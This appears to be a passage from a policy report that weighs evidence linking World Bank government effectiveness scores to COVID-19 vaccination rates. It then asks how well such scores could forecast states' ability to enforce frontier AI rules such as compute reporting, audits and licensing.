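Part of the conflict may come from how the studies group countries. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are rich countries that vaccinated quickly, but neither belongs to the OECD. Lupu and Tiganasu count them as high-income, while Aida and Shoji count them as non-OECD, so they could strengthen the association in both groups.

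Lupu and Tiganasu's published coefficients may also come from a different model than the one they describe. They report using country fixed effects, which remove everything about a country that stays constant during the study. The World Bank publishes its governance scores once a year, so each country's score should have been the same in all four quarters of 2021, and country fixed effects would have left no variation in effectiveness to study. The coefficients are therefore poor grounds for saying that effectiveness matters more in rich countries.

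A firmer reason for caution about rich states is that their effectiveness scores are similar. Lupu and Tiganasu's data measure effectiveness as a percentile rank from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 29 across all countries but only 13 among high-income ones. Even if a given difference in effectiveness matters equally everywhere, the typical difference between two rich countries would predict less than half the vaccination gap predicted by the typical difference between any two countries. A slow approval process or a late order could easily hide a gap that small, so the score is much less useful for comparing Denmark with Germany than for comparing Denmark with Haiti.

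### When willingness became the limit

By late 2021 some rich countries had bought more vaccine than they needed, and the remaining obstacle was often that people did not want it. If government effectiveness had helped only with scarce supplies and difficult logistics, its link with vaccination should have weakened.

The association between government effectiveness and vaccination weakened during 2021 but did not disappear. In separate regressions for each quarter, Lupu and Tiganasu's coefficient on effectiveness fell from 0.258 in March to 0.162 in June and 0.139 in September, then was 0.147 in December. The regressions control for how many people each country had already vaccinated, so the later coefficients measure any advantage that effective countries gained beyond their early lead. The decline suggests that these countries were still extending their lead, but more slowly.

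Booster uptake is a better test of willingness, because governments usually left boosters to individual choice. *Institutional quality and COVID-19 vaccination* (Del Bo, 2023) covers first doses, full courses and boosters in up to 86 countries. An extra point of government effectiveness was associated with 8 percentage points more people having a first dose, and 10 points more having a full course or a booster.

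The link between government effectiveness and vaccination was at least as strong for boosters as for first doses. But Del Bo did not adjust for GDP per capita, and rich countries could offer boosters sooner. The result is therefore good evidence that effective states stayed ahead, but much weaker evidence that their effectiveness was the reason.

Trust in government also predicted all three outcomes. In countries where ten percentage points more people trusted the national government, coverage was 3 to 4 points higher. Del Bo tested trust and effectiveness in separate regressions, so the results can't show whether people trusted effective governments more and accepted vaccines for that reason.

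Surveys of individuals support the role of trust. In *Trust and vaccine hesitancy during the COVID-19 pandemic*, which covers 113 countries, people who trusted their government were more willing to be vaccinated. A more detailed comparison of seven countries found that trust in health institutions and a tendency to believe conspiracy theories were the most reliable predictors of whether people were willing. *Vaccine hesitancy and trust in sub-Saharan Africa* reports a similar link between trust in government and willingness to take each of three vaccines in a six-country sample.

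Willingness to be vaccinated also seems to have led to more vaccinations. *Spatiotemporal trends in COVID-19 vaccine sentiments on a social media platform*, which covers November 2020 to March 2022, found that users were more accepting of vaccines in countries with more trust in government, even after adjustment for other national characteristics. Countries with more accepting users also had higher vaccination coverage.

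There is less evidence for 2022. Lupu and Tiganasu describe an international partnership, set up in January 2022, that helped 34 countries with very low coverage deliver vaccines. Ethiopia's coverage rose from 3 percent that month to more than 33 percent in July. The general quality of Ethiopia's civil service can hardly have changed much in six months, so outside help, better supplies or a new push by the government probably caused the increase. Without a comparison group, we cannot tell how much each contributed.

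Searches up to early December 2026 found no cross-country study of government effectiveness and vaccination that focused on 2022, and no later review or reanalysis that combines the earlier results. The searches may have missed one.

### Preparedness scores and infections

Before the pandemic, experts had tried to measure how well each country would cope with one. The World Health Organization ran voluntary assessments called Joint External Evaluations, and the Global Health Security Index rated countries' ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) tested these scores in 177 countries, using data from January 2020 to September 2021.

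They looked at infections per person and the share of infected people who died. After adjusting for conditions such as age, season, altitude and national income, they tested each possible explanation separately. Neither the two preparedness scores nor government effectiveness predicted either outcome.

Trust in government, trust in other people and low corruption did predict fewer infections, though not a lower death rate among the infected. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that, if the links are causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented about 13 percent of infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40 percent.

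Bollyky and colleagues compared vaccine coverage only with trust and corruption, and only in upper-middle- and high-income countries, where vaccines were easier to get. Both kinds of trust and low corruption were associated with higher coverage. These results do not contradict the link between government effectiveness and vaccination, because the study did not test it.

Vaccinating people is also a different task for a state from preventing infections. A health ministry can organise clinics and deliveries largely through its own staff, but infections depend more on what millions of people do every day, often where no official can see them.

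The Global Health Security Index did not predict infections in Bollyky and colleagues' study, but Deb and colleagues' results for vaccination still held when they used it as an alternative measure of health infrastructure. A score can therefore be informative about one government task but not about another, even within the same emergency.

Poor records could explain some of the weak results for infections. According to *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, more effective governments had more complete data on infections and deaths. A country that misses most of its cases appears to have had fewer infections than a similar country that counts them properly. Bollyky and colleagues used estimates corrected for under-reporting, which reduces the problem but makes their results depend on how accurate the corrections are.

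### Correlation and cause

Aida and Shoji, like Tatar and colleagues, used governance scores from 2019, before any COVID-19 vaccine existed, so fast vaccination could not have raised those scores. But a common cause, such as wealth or a long history of public trust, could still have improved both governance and vaccination. Researchers can adjust only for the common causes they have measured, which is why Aida and Shoji describe their results as correlational.

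The number of studies also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Many of them use the same World Bank scores and the same public database of doses, and nearly all cover the same few months. They are closer to repeated analyses of one event than to independent tests. If something unusual about early 2021 favoured well-governed countries, most of the studies would be biased in the same way.

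Someone forecasting the next vaccine rollout could reasonably use effectiveness scores without knowing why they predicted the last one, as long as the two rollouts were similar. Forecasting how well states will do a different task, such as auditing an AI company, requires some idea of why effective states did better. Some of their advantage should carry over if it came from officials who were good at carrying out complicated plans, but it might not if those states could afford early orders or had citizens who trusted them.

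The vaccine studies only partly separate these explanations. Aida and Shoji suggest that good governance could have helped through faster purchasing, better delivery within the country or less public reluctance. They argue that reluctance alone can't explain the earlier first doses, since a country needs only a few willing people to begin. But they can't separate purchasing from delivery with their data, and delivery most resembles carrying out policy at home.

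## What does the government effectiveness score measure?

Nearly all the vaccination studies used the World Bank's government effectiveness score, which compiles other people's opinions of governments. Many of these opinions are about roads, schools and trains, and some are about health services. None are about AI, and few are about how a state deals with large companies.

Government effectiveness is one of six scores in the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, which cover more than 200 countries and territories. In its December 2025 edition, which has data up to 2024, the Bank changed its method and recalculated every score back to 1996. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the new method. Searches up to early December 2026 found no later edition.

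### The opinions behind the score

The Bank uses 35 sources for the six scores, and 21 of them feed government effectiveness. It treats seven of these as globally representative:

- The Economist Intelligence Unit and the PRS Group, which sell risk ratings, assess the quality of the bureaucracy.
- The World Economic Forum asks business executives about seaports, trains, roads and primary schools.
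- Gallup asks the public about public transport, roads and schools.
- The World Bank's own survey asks firms whether electricity, transport and tax administration hold them back.
- Crisis24 rates security services, and S&P Global rates the risks of infrastructure disruption and state failure.

The other 14 sources cover particular regions or groups of countries. Development banks, for example, rate the public administration and budgeting of poorer countries that borrow from them. The question closest to enforcement is about how capable the government is of enforcing laws and implementing policies. It comes from the Asian Barometer, which covers only 16 economies.

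Several regional surveys cover health care, and an African source includes public campaigns that warn of epidemics. In those regions, part of the score therefore measures something close to the ability to vaccinate people. This makes the score's link with vaccination less surprising and is a reason to expect a weaker link with the ability to audit an AI company.

Some of the surveys also include questions about trust in government. The 2025 revision added the Arab and Asian Barometers and the Eurobarometer, which measures this trust in EU countries. A researcher who compares trust and effectiveness as rival explanations of European states' performance will now be using some of the same survey answers in both measures.

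### How the Bank combines them

The Bank first converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 1. It averages the relevant questions within each source, so a survey with ten questions counts no more than a survey with one. It then applies an unobserved components model, a statistical method that treats each source as a noisy reading of something nobody can observe directly:

yₖ = αₖ + βₖ(g + εₖ)

Here yₖ is a country's rating from source k, and g is its true effectiveness. αₖ and βₖ allow for the fact that some sources mark more generously than others or spread their marks more widely. εₖ is the source's error, with a typical size of σₖ. Undoing αₖ and βₖ puts the readings on a common scale, where the Bank gives source k the weight

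wₖ = (1/σₖ²) / (1 + Σ 1/σⱼ²)

The sum includes every source that covers the country. The source weights add up to less than 1, and the remaining weight goes to the world average.

Suppose only two sources cover a country, their typical errors are 0.5 and 1, and the world average is 0. The first source gets a weight of 4/6 and the second 1/6. If their readings are 1.5 and 0.9, the Bank gives the country a score of 1.15. This is lower than the simple average of 1.20 because the remaining sixth of the weight goes to the world average.

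The standard error of the score is 1/√(1 + Σ 1/σₖ²), which is 0.41 in this example. Multiplying it by 1.64 gives the Bank's margin of error, 0.67, so the country's true effectiveness has a 90 percent chance of being between 0.48 and 1.82. More sources narrow the margin. According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a score based on one source has a margin about twice as wide as a score based on five, and the typical country has about nine sources.

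The model estimates each source's error from how well it agrees with the others, so sources that agree get more weight. This works well if their mistakes are independent. If several risk analysts share a mistaken impression of a country, the model will treat their agreement as precision, and the published margin of error will be too narrow.

### The 2025 changes

Scores on the original scale typically run from about −2.5 to 2.5, and one point is about one standard deviation across countries. The vaccine study's coefficient uses this scale. The old method fixed the world average at zero every year, so a country's score would not change if every country improved by the same amount. The new method allows the average to change over time.

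The Bank also added a score from 0 to 100. A hypothetical country with the best possible mark from every globally representative source would get 100, and one with the worst possible marks would get 0. Earlier editions instead gave percentile ranks, which also run from 0 to 100. A percentile rank of 76 means a country did better than about 76 percent of the others, while a score of 76 means it is about three quarters of the way from the worst possible marks to the best.

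Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank, reports that the United Arab Emirates scores 1.26 on the original scale and 75.84 on the new one. The world average for effectiveness is in the low to mid 50s on the new scale, so one original point equals very roughly 18 new ones. Multiplying the vaccine coefficient by a difference on the new scale would therefore give the wrong result.

The World Bank has also changed its definition of government effectiveness. An older version included the civil service's independence from political pressure. The 2025 wording leaves this out, though one African source still covers political interference. That independence could matter a great deal for a regulator facing a company with friends in government.

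### Which score comes closest to supervising a company?

The World Bank's regulatory quality score is less suited to measuring whether a state can enforce AI rules than its name suggests. The Bank defines regulatory quality as the ability to make and implement policies that promote private sector development, and much of the score measures how little regulation burdens business. Its sources cover red tape, price controls, tariffs and the time managers spend dealing with regulations. A government that introduced strict licensing for frontier models and enforced it well could therefore score lower.

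The "Regulatory Enforcement" rating, one component of the World Bank's regulatory quality score, fits much better. The World Justice Project, a non-profit, produces it using household surveys and experts. But it is only one of seven globally representative sources for the regulatory quality score, so a country's overall score may be a poor guide to how well it enforces regulations.

The rule of law score covers judicial independence, contract enforcement, the fairness of the courts and how far people follow society's rules. These are relevant to whether a fine would survive an appeal and whether a powerful company would pay it. The score also includes muggings, theft and organised crime, which have little to do with supervising OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The control of corruption score is also relevant because it covers capture of the state by private interests.

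Of the three, the rule of law score comes closest to measuring a state's power to compel a company, and the government effectiveness score comes closest to measuring its ability to staff and run the agency that would do so. Neither measures technical skill. A study of enforcement should test both scores and, separately, the World Justice Project's component.

The choice of score often makes little difference because the scores are correlated. The new method strengthens the correlation by letting one question count towards two scores. Singapore ranks first in the world for both government effectiveness (2.28) and regulatory quality (2.13). But the United Arab Emirates leads its region in effectiveness with 1.26, while its rule of law score is at most 0.50, the score of Qatar, which leads the region on that measure. A forecast based on effectiveness would therefore be much more favourable to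 the Emirates than one based on the rule of law.

### Criticisms and the Bank's replies

An old worry about scores based on perceptions is that an analyst who sees a booming economy may assume that the civil service is good. Jiang and colleagues accept that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence perceptions, and advise users to consult administrative records and audits too. They also defend perceptions as evidence, because firms and citizens act on what they expect officials to do, some failings leave no written record, and a government can't easily raise its score by passing a law that nobody enforces.

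That last point is an advantage here, because counting AI statutes has that weakness. But the defence doesn't show how much of the score reflects prosperity. Adjusting for GDP per capita, as the vaccine study's fullest model did, should remove much of any bonus states get for being rich, but it would not remove a bonus for recent growth or a long-standing reputation.

Critics can also object that business has too much influence on the score. Commercial risk-rating firms supply about 40 percent of the country-year observations behind it, surveys of households and firms a third, international organisations 17 percent and non-governmental organisations 10 percent. The score therefore relies heavily on people who advise investors, although these shares of observations are not the sources' weights in the final average.

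The Bank replies that no single source drives the results. Jiang and colleagues recalculated the scores 35 times, leaving out a different source each time, and the new scores correlated with the originals at 0.96 to 1.00. Giving every source equal weight also made little difference, with correlations of at least 0.97. These tests support the Bank's claim, but they cannot detect a bias that most of the sources share. Removing all the commercial ratings at once would be a better test of the objection.

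The remaining criticism is that one number cannot describe a whole state. The World Bank largely agrees. It warns that the scores are often too coarse to guide specific reforms and points users to the underlying indicators. It also refuses to combine its six scores into one, partly because the result would be too broad to interpret. The government effectiveness score is open to much the same objection, because it combines train services with the quality of the bureaucracy.

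This problem is worse for frontier AI than for vaccination. A vaccination campaign draws on clinics, transport, local government and public information, so an average across the whole government may describe it fairly well. An AI regulator may consist of a few dozen specialists, and a government could hire or lose them without any executive or household in the surveys noticing.

The score also changes slowly. Between 2004 and 2024, only about 0.5 percent of countries had a statistically significant fall in government effectiveness. When a source has no new data for a year, the Bank reuses the last available figure. The score therefore describes a state's long-run administrative quality and would be a poor way to track whether the state had built a capable AI authority since 2023.

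### Which differences exceed the error?

The Bank's rule of thumb is that two countries' scores differ significantly only if their 90 percent intervals do not overlap. In 2024, the intervals did not overlap for roughly 60 percent of country pairs. Most of the remaining pairs have similar scores, as two well-run states usually do.

Trading Economics' *Cape Verde*, which republishes World Bank data, gives a standard error of 0.25 for that country's 2023 score. If two countries had standard errors of that size, each score would have a margin of 0.41, and the scores would have to differ by more than 0.82 for their intervals not to overlap. A direct test of the difference at the usual 95 percent level would be less strict, requiring a gap of about 0.69 if the errors were independent.

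The table applies the Bank's rule to several gaps, assuming a standard error of 0.25 for both countries. It also shows what the vaccine coefficient of 0.828 would predict for each gap.

| Gap in government effectiveness | Predicted ratio of doses per person | Do the 90 percent intervals overlap? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.09 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 1.28 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | Yes |
| 1.02 (Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, 2024) | 2.33 | No |

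Singapore clearly scores higher than the Emirates, since their confidence intervals would overlap only if their standard errors averaged more than 0.31. Trading Economics' *United States* lists a US score of 1.22 for 2023, calculated under the old method. Unless the revision changed that score substantially, the measure cannot distinguish the United States from the Emirates, although their political systems and technology industries have little in common.

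A gap of 0.3 between two countries' scores is well within the margin of error, and its predicted effect is small. The predicted ratio of their doses per person is e^(0.828 × 0.3), or about 1.3. If the lower-scoring country gave 10 doses per 100 people, the higher-scoring one would have given about 13. Given the uncertainty in the coefficient, the ratio could be from 1.1 to 1.5. By the vaccine study's estimates, starting six days earlier would have made as much difference.

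### Why a good predictor can fail among similar states

Height is a good predictor of which adults can touch a basketball hoop, but a poor one among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. Statisticians call this range restriction. When members of a group vary little on the predictor, other differences explain more of the variation in the outcome, so the correlation falls even though the underlying relationship is unchanged.

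If r is the correlation across all countries, and u is the predictor's standard deviation in the narrower group divided by its standard deviation overall, the correlation in the narrower group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The formula assumes that the slope and the influence of other factors stay the same. Pattanshetty and colleagues found a correlation of 0.77 between effectiveness and vaccine coverage, which can serve as r. For high-income countries, u is about 0.45 in Lupu and Tiganasu's data. With these values, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.48 among high-income countries. Effectiveness would then account for 23 percent of the variation in coverage, down from 59 percent. This is only a rough illustration, since the figures come from different studies and scales.

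Measurement error also makes similar states harder to compare. A standard error of 0.25 gives an error variance of 0.0625, which is about 6 percent of the true variance among all countries, where the standard deviation is about 1. In a group of similar states with a standard deviation of 0.4, it would be 39 percent, so many of the apparent differences within the group would be noise.

Comparing only a few states would also give an imprecise estimate. If a researcher compared eight states and found a correlation of 0.48 between effectiveness and enforcement, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.34 to 0.89. That range includes a very strong positive relationship, no relationship, and a negative one in which less effective states enforce somewhat better.

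## How does enforcing an AI rule differ from vaccinating a population?

Enforcing frontier rules mostly takes different abilities from vaccination, so even a perfectly accurate effectiveness score would help little in forecasting AI enforcement. In early 2021, vaccination meant repeating a simple task millions of times for people who mostly wanted it. Regulators supervising frontier developers must use methods that experts are still working out to make a small number of hard judgements about rich companies, some of which will resist. Of the three frontier AI rules, compute reporting has the most in common with vaccination and licensing the least.

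### Four questions about a task

Asking how capable a state is makes little sense without asking what it has to do, as Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2017) argue in *Building State Capability*. They sort government tasks with four questions:

- Does the task take many transactions, or can a few people do it?
- Do the staff have to use judgement, based on facts that an outsider would struggle to check?
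- Do the staff provide a service or impose an obligation?
- Is there an accepted method, or do the staff have to invent one?

They class vaccination as logistics, work in which many people follow a simple script based on facts anyone can check. Nearly every child gets the same vaccines, so the nurse needs to know only the child's age and which vaccines the child has already had, whereas a doctor has to treat chest pain differently from a sore knee. COVID-19 vaccination fitted this description well while doses were scarce, but less well once reluctance became the obstacle, because there is no reliable formula for persuading people to look after their health.

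The table shows how vaccination and the three frontier AI rules compare on these questions.

| Task | Number of cases | Judgement needed | Service or obligation | Accepted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Millions | Little | Service | Yes |
| Compute reporting | Tens | Some | Obligation | Mostly |
| Audits | Tens | A great deal | Obligation | Partly |
| Licensing | Tens | A great deal | Obligation | No |

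The most obvious difference is that enforcing an AI rule involves far fewer cases. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A country of ten million people that gave 20 vaccine doses per 100 people carried out two million vaccinations.

Frontier supervision involves so few cases that it resembles what Andrews and colleagues call elite tasks, such as monetary policy, whose main decisions in the United States rest with a dozen or so people. But a central bank's interest rate decision largely takes effect by itself, while a developer may fight an order to keep its model off the market. This makes supervision more like policing or tax collection, which the book groups separately as tasks that impose obligations. Another group, "wicked hard", covers tasks without an accepted method.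 Tasks in both groups involve large numbers of transactions, so neither group quite describes a few dozen cases with powerful companies and unsettled methods.

Governments also learn about failures differently when they enforce an obligation than when they provide a service. People who wanted a vaccine and could not get one complained, but a developer that nobody audits has no reason to. The AI Act partly makes up for this by letting companies that build products on a model complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. Obligations also give people a reason to pressure officials. A favourable decision about a frontier model could be worth a great deal to its developer, whereas few people would gain much by bribing a nurse to record the wrong age.

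### Compute reporting

To run a compute reporting rule, a state has to find out how many operations went into training a model. For many large language models, the developer can estimate this from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

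Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is more than three times the EU's threshold, so the developer would have to notify the Commission. It is only about a third of the 10^26 operations that would have triggered reporting under President Biden's revoked order. The example is close to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train.

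The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold. This can happen before training finishes, because developers allocate computing power to a large run in advance. The notification includes the developer's estimate to two significant figures and an explanation of how the developer reached it.

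The estimate may be off by up to 30 percent. For the model above, this gives a range from 2.5 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25, which doesn't change its status. But a model estimated at 0.9 × 10^25 could be over the threshold without its developer having broken the accuracy rule.

Developers also have to judge which computing to count. If a developer uses a model to write 100 practice problems and trains on the best ten, the computing used to write all 100 counts. Computing used for failed experiments doesn't count, and neither does the computing used to train an older, larger model whose outputs the new one was trained to imitate.

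Officials can check the total against the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's top speed in operations per second, and U is the share of that speed they reached. Nvidia's H100 chip has a top speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. At half speed, 10,000 of these chips would take 84 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If the developer had used all of them for 84 days but reported only 0.9 × 10^25 operations, the report would be true only if the chips had averaged an eighth of their top speed, and an official would have good reason to ask why the company was paying for so much unused capacity.

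If the developer rented its chips, the cloud provider can confirm how many it used and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) found that providers already record this for billing and that customers can hardly falsify it. Providers also track power use and network traffic, which help to show whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. Customers can disguise these signals, though doing so probably slows their work. Providers normally can't see the customer's code or data, so they can't tell what data a model was trained on or whether the developer ran a safety test.

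*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that nobody had systematically tested how easily a developer could disguise a training run. By September, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) had tested this on a single chip in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. Using power draw alone, they could separate training from other work with 97 percent accuracy. They then tried four ways of making training look like the running of a finished model. For three of the four, a detector prepared for other disguises still caught at least 99 percent of the training. This is encouraging, but they had a probe attached to the chip, and a frontier run uses thousands of chips in a building that the developer or its cloud provider controls.

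Cloud records also have gaps that better detection would not close. If a developer split the example run equally among four cloud providers, each would handle 0.9 × 10^25 operations, and none would see a run above the threshold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers add up each customer's computing and report it twice a year, and concludes that providers would probably have to share information to catch a run split this way.

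Data centres that developers own are a bigger problem, because officials may have no outside provider to ask for usage records. When Google trains a model on its own computers, the records come from Google itself. Heim and colleagues argue that companies should not escape the rules by labelling such computing as internal. Applying the rules to internal computing would produce the records, but officials would still need an independent way to check them, such as an inspection or the site's electricity use.

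If a developer reports nothing, outsiders can only roughly estimate a model's training compute. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers the figure from the model's test results. In trials on models with known totals, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough for deciding which developers to question, but far too imprecise to prove that a model near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP broke the rule. Epoch listed 22 further models that it could not confidently place below that threshold.

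The threshold also goes out of date. Governments use computing as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because developers can estimate it before training, while the abilities may become apparent only afterwards. Better algorithms can let a model reach the same abilities with less computing and stay below the threshold, while cheaper chips bring more models above it, including some far from the frontier. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. That is three to nine times Epoch's count, but still far fewer than the number of people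 in a vaccination campaign.

Much of the work in compute reporting is ordinary administration, such as logging notifications, chasing late ones and comparing them with bills. A state with a well-run tax office should be good at this, so government effectiveness is most likely to predict success here. It is less likely to predict whether a state will find a developer that hides a training run, because that takes engineers and a right to enter data centres.

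### Audits

An audit takes access to the model, the competence to test it and enough independence to report a bad result.

A serious evaluation of an AI model can require powers over a company that vaccinating people does not. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission may ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the computers that host it, and for every level of access that the company gives its own employees. It sets a deadline for the company to comply. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, since a company that could watch the tests might learn to pass them.

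Access is of little use to auditors who don't know what to look for. Schuett and colleagues assume that many safety practices are still at an early stage and that developers are in the best position to improve them. An auditor may therefore have to learn what good practice looks like partly from the company under examination. Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to be better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules for it, which favours audits over checklists. But different evaluators may reach different judgements. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods, and it plans to take this into account in enforcement.

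An auditor can find a violation only by running the right test. If a model gives useful help with a cyberattack during a test, the auditor has clear evidence of a dangerous ability. If it doesn't, the model may lack the ability, or the test may have been too weak to bring it out. Vaccination doesn't have this problem, because the nurse giving the dose knows whether the patient has had it.

The number of completed audits is a poor measure of success. Andrews and colleagues describe a Brazilian labour inspectorate that aimed to make workplaces safer but for years tracked only inspectors' visits and the violations they recorded. An AI authority could easily do the same by counting only the evaluations it had finished.

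Auditors struggle to be independent because the company they audit often chooses and pays them. Andrews and colleagues report that when firms hired their own emissions auditors, the results were predictably biased. Under the EU regulation, the Commission avoids this problem in the evaluations it orders by appointing the experts itself. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The company may object to an expert, and the Commission can end the appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt.

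Strict independence rules can make it harder for a government to find competent auditors, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a frontier developer or would like to. If the government excluded everyone with past ties to the industry, the remaining auditors could be impartial but unable to do the job.

### Licensing

Belfield (2024) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that licensing could develop gradually out of reporting. At first, developers would only tell the government about planned training runs. Later, they would submit a written case that a run was acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. The case would cover the model's expected abilities, the developer's security and its testing plans. Eventually, regulators would have to approve the run before it started and the finished model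 before its release.

The officials would need criteria for what counts as acceptably safe. The closest task in the pandemic was approving the vaccines, which is different from giving them. Drug regulators could look at trials that compared how many vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers fell ill. An official who has to approve a training run cannot test the model, because it does not exist yet. Japan's late start suggests that approval also did not depend only on general administrative quality.

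A licensing law also needs deadlines and a rule for what happens when officials miss them. If silence counts as approval, an understaffed regulator will end up licensing models it has never examined. If silence blocks the run, the regulator will come under pressure to hurry. If the developer in the earlier example had 10,000 chips waiting at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, and no other use for them, a 30-day delay would cost it about $14 million. Belfield thinks the burden would be modest, because only a few companies can do frontier runs, each does only one or two a year, and they already assess the risks for themselves. That may be right about the paperwork, but a refusal would cost a developer far more than either the paperwork or the wait.

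The state therefore needs the power to refuse and the means to enforce a refusal. The EU has no licensing rule for frontier models, but the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market, even before opening formal proceedings, if it finds that the developer appears to have broken the law and that there is an urgent risk of serious damage. Unlike under a licensing rule, the model may be sold unless the Commission acts. Applicants would complain about delays at an incompetent licensing office, but the Commission's failure to use its power when it should might go unnoticed.

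A violation is easier to detect when the licence covers releasing a model than when it covers training one. Anyone can see that a company has released a model without permission, but a secret training run leaves traces only in data centres. Belfield therefore suggests regular usage reports and, in time, inspections. He also discusses sending small mathematical problems to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that a chip is busy with an unreported run.

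Refusal works best before training. Sastry and colleagues point out that a government can deny access to chips because they are physical objects, while trained models are easy to share. Once a developer has posted a model's weights online, a regulator can't retrieve the copies. Belfield would let companies stockpile large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight. Heim and colleagues note that cloud providers can already cut off a customer's account. But a government can use these methods only if it has some control over the chips or the cloud providers.

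### Do the vaccine study's two steps carry over?

The vaccine study separated getting vaccines from giving them. In frontier AI, getting vaccines corresponds to having reach over developers. A state has legal reach if its law applies to a developer, and practical reach if it controls something the developer needs, such as its headquarters, data centres, chips or a large market. Giving vaccines corresponds to using that reach to check reports, carry out audits or decide on licences.

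The parallel is useful because a state can fail either to get the means to act or to use them. Even an excellent health ministry can't vaccinate anyone without vaccines, and Singapore's world-leading effectiveness score gives it no power over a developer in California. In the vaccine study, effectiveness predicted doses among countries that had already started vaccinating. By analogy, it should predict enforcement only among states that already have power over developers, so forecasters must first identify those states.

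The study's measure of external capacity would be of little help in judging whether a government can enforce rules on AI companies. Soft presence includes tourism and sporting results, which give a government no obvious leverage over OpenAI. Market size and control of chips or data centres seem much more relevant, and these are closer to economic power. The study's evidence that soft power mattered more than economic power was weak even for vaccines, and there is no good reason to extend it to AI.

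Treating the steps as separate is also a problem because a state can lose some of its reach over a developer by using it, whereas giving a dose did not make the manufacturer cancel the next delivery. Suppose a new audit rule in a small country would cost a developer $30 million a year. If the developer earns $20 million a year there, it will probably leave. If it earns $2 billion, it will probably pay. A government that expects the developer to leave may decide not to enforce the rule, even if its regulator is excellent. A researcher would then see weak enforcement in a well-run state and might wrongly conclude that effectiveness doesn't matter.

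A state can also benefit from enforcement that it could not carry out itself. If an audit in the EU leads a developer to fix a dangerous fault in its model, people in Ghana who use the same model are safer too, whereas a vaccine dose used in Germany was no longer available to Ghana. Weak enforcement in a small state may therefore do less harm than a slow vaccine rollout did, provided that some larger state enforces its rules and the developer makes the same fix everywhere.

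Enforcing an AI rule differs from vaccinating a population most in what counts as success. Each dose adds to the total, so a country that vaccinates 90 percent of the people it meant to reach has achieved most of its goal, but a regulator that catches 90 percent of violations may still miss the one that leads to a disaster. If ten developers each commit a serious violation, and the regulator has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each one, its chance of catching them all is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The vaccine study's model predicts how many doses a country gives. Even if government effectiveness similarly predicted how many reports a regulator checks or audits it finishes, it might be a much weaker predictor of whether the regulator would catch the worst violation.

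### Can one good agency make up for a weak state?

Development scholars call unusually capable agencies inside weaker states "pockets of effectiveness". Andrews and colleagues observe that many countries maintain very strong elite institutions, such as central banks, top courts, research universities and leading hospitals, even where much of the state is dysfunctional or corrupt. Such an institution may need only a few hundred core professionals who, like heart surgeons, hold one another to a high standard because they care what their peers think.

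Andrews and colleagues warn that these successes don't show that a country could manage a task with many more transactions. Vaccination is such a task because it needs competent staff in every district. Conversely, a state that struggles to run thousands of clinics may still be able to run one good office. If so, the skill of a single agency may matter more for enforcing frontier AI rules than the average skill across government, and a country's vaccination record could be a poor guide to how well it would audit a developer.

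Suppose a hypothetical country with a government effectiveness score of 1.5 assigns enforcement of its AI law to a telecommunications regulator with four lawyers. A second country has a score of 0, but its president sets up an AI office and pays 40 experienced engineers what they could earn in industry. If both countries get access to the same model, the second will almost certainly test it better.

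If the developer refuses to give access, the second country's office has to go to court, where the case may take years or the judge may give in to pressure. The finance ministry may cut the engineers' salaries, and they will leave. If the president's brother invests in the developer, the head of the office may be fired. The first country's lawyers know much less about AI, but they may have reliable courts, a secure budget and a government that does not interfere in their work.

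Andrews and colleagues also provide much of the support for the case against relying on pockets of effectiveness. They stress that an agency can perform badly because of failures outside it, such as when politicians use public bodies to reward supporters or a government assigns duties without funding them. Most of the elite institutions they cite also have an easier job than an AI regulator. A hospital provides something its patients want, and a central bank can set interest rates without asking a company to obey. Their success is only limited evidence that a weak state could sustain an agency that must confront some of the richest companies in the world.

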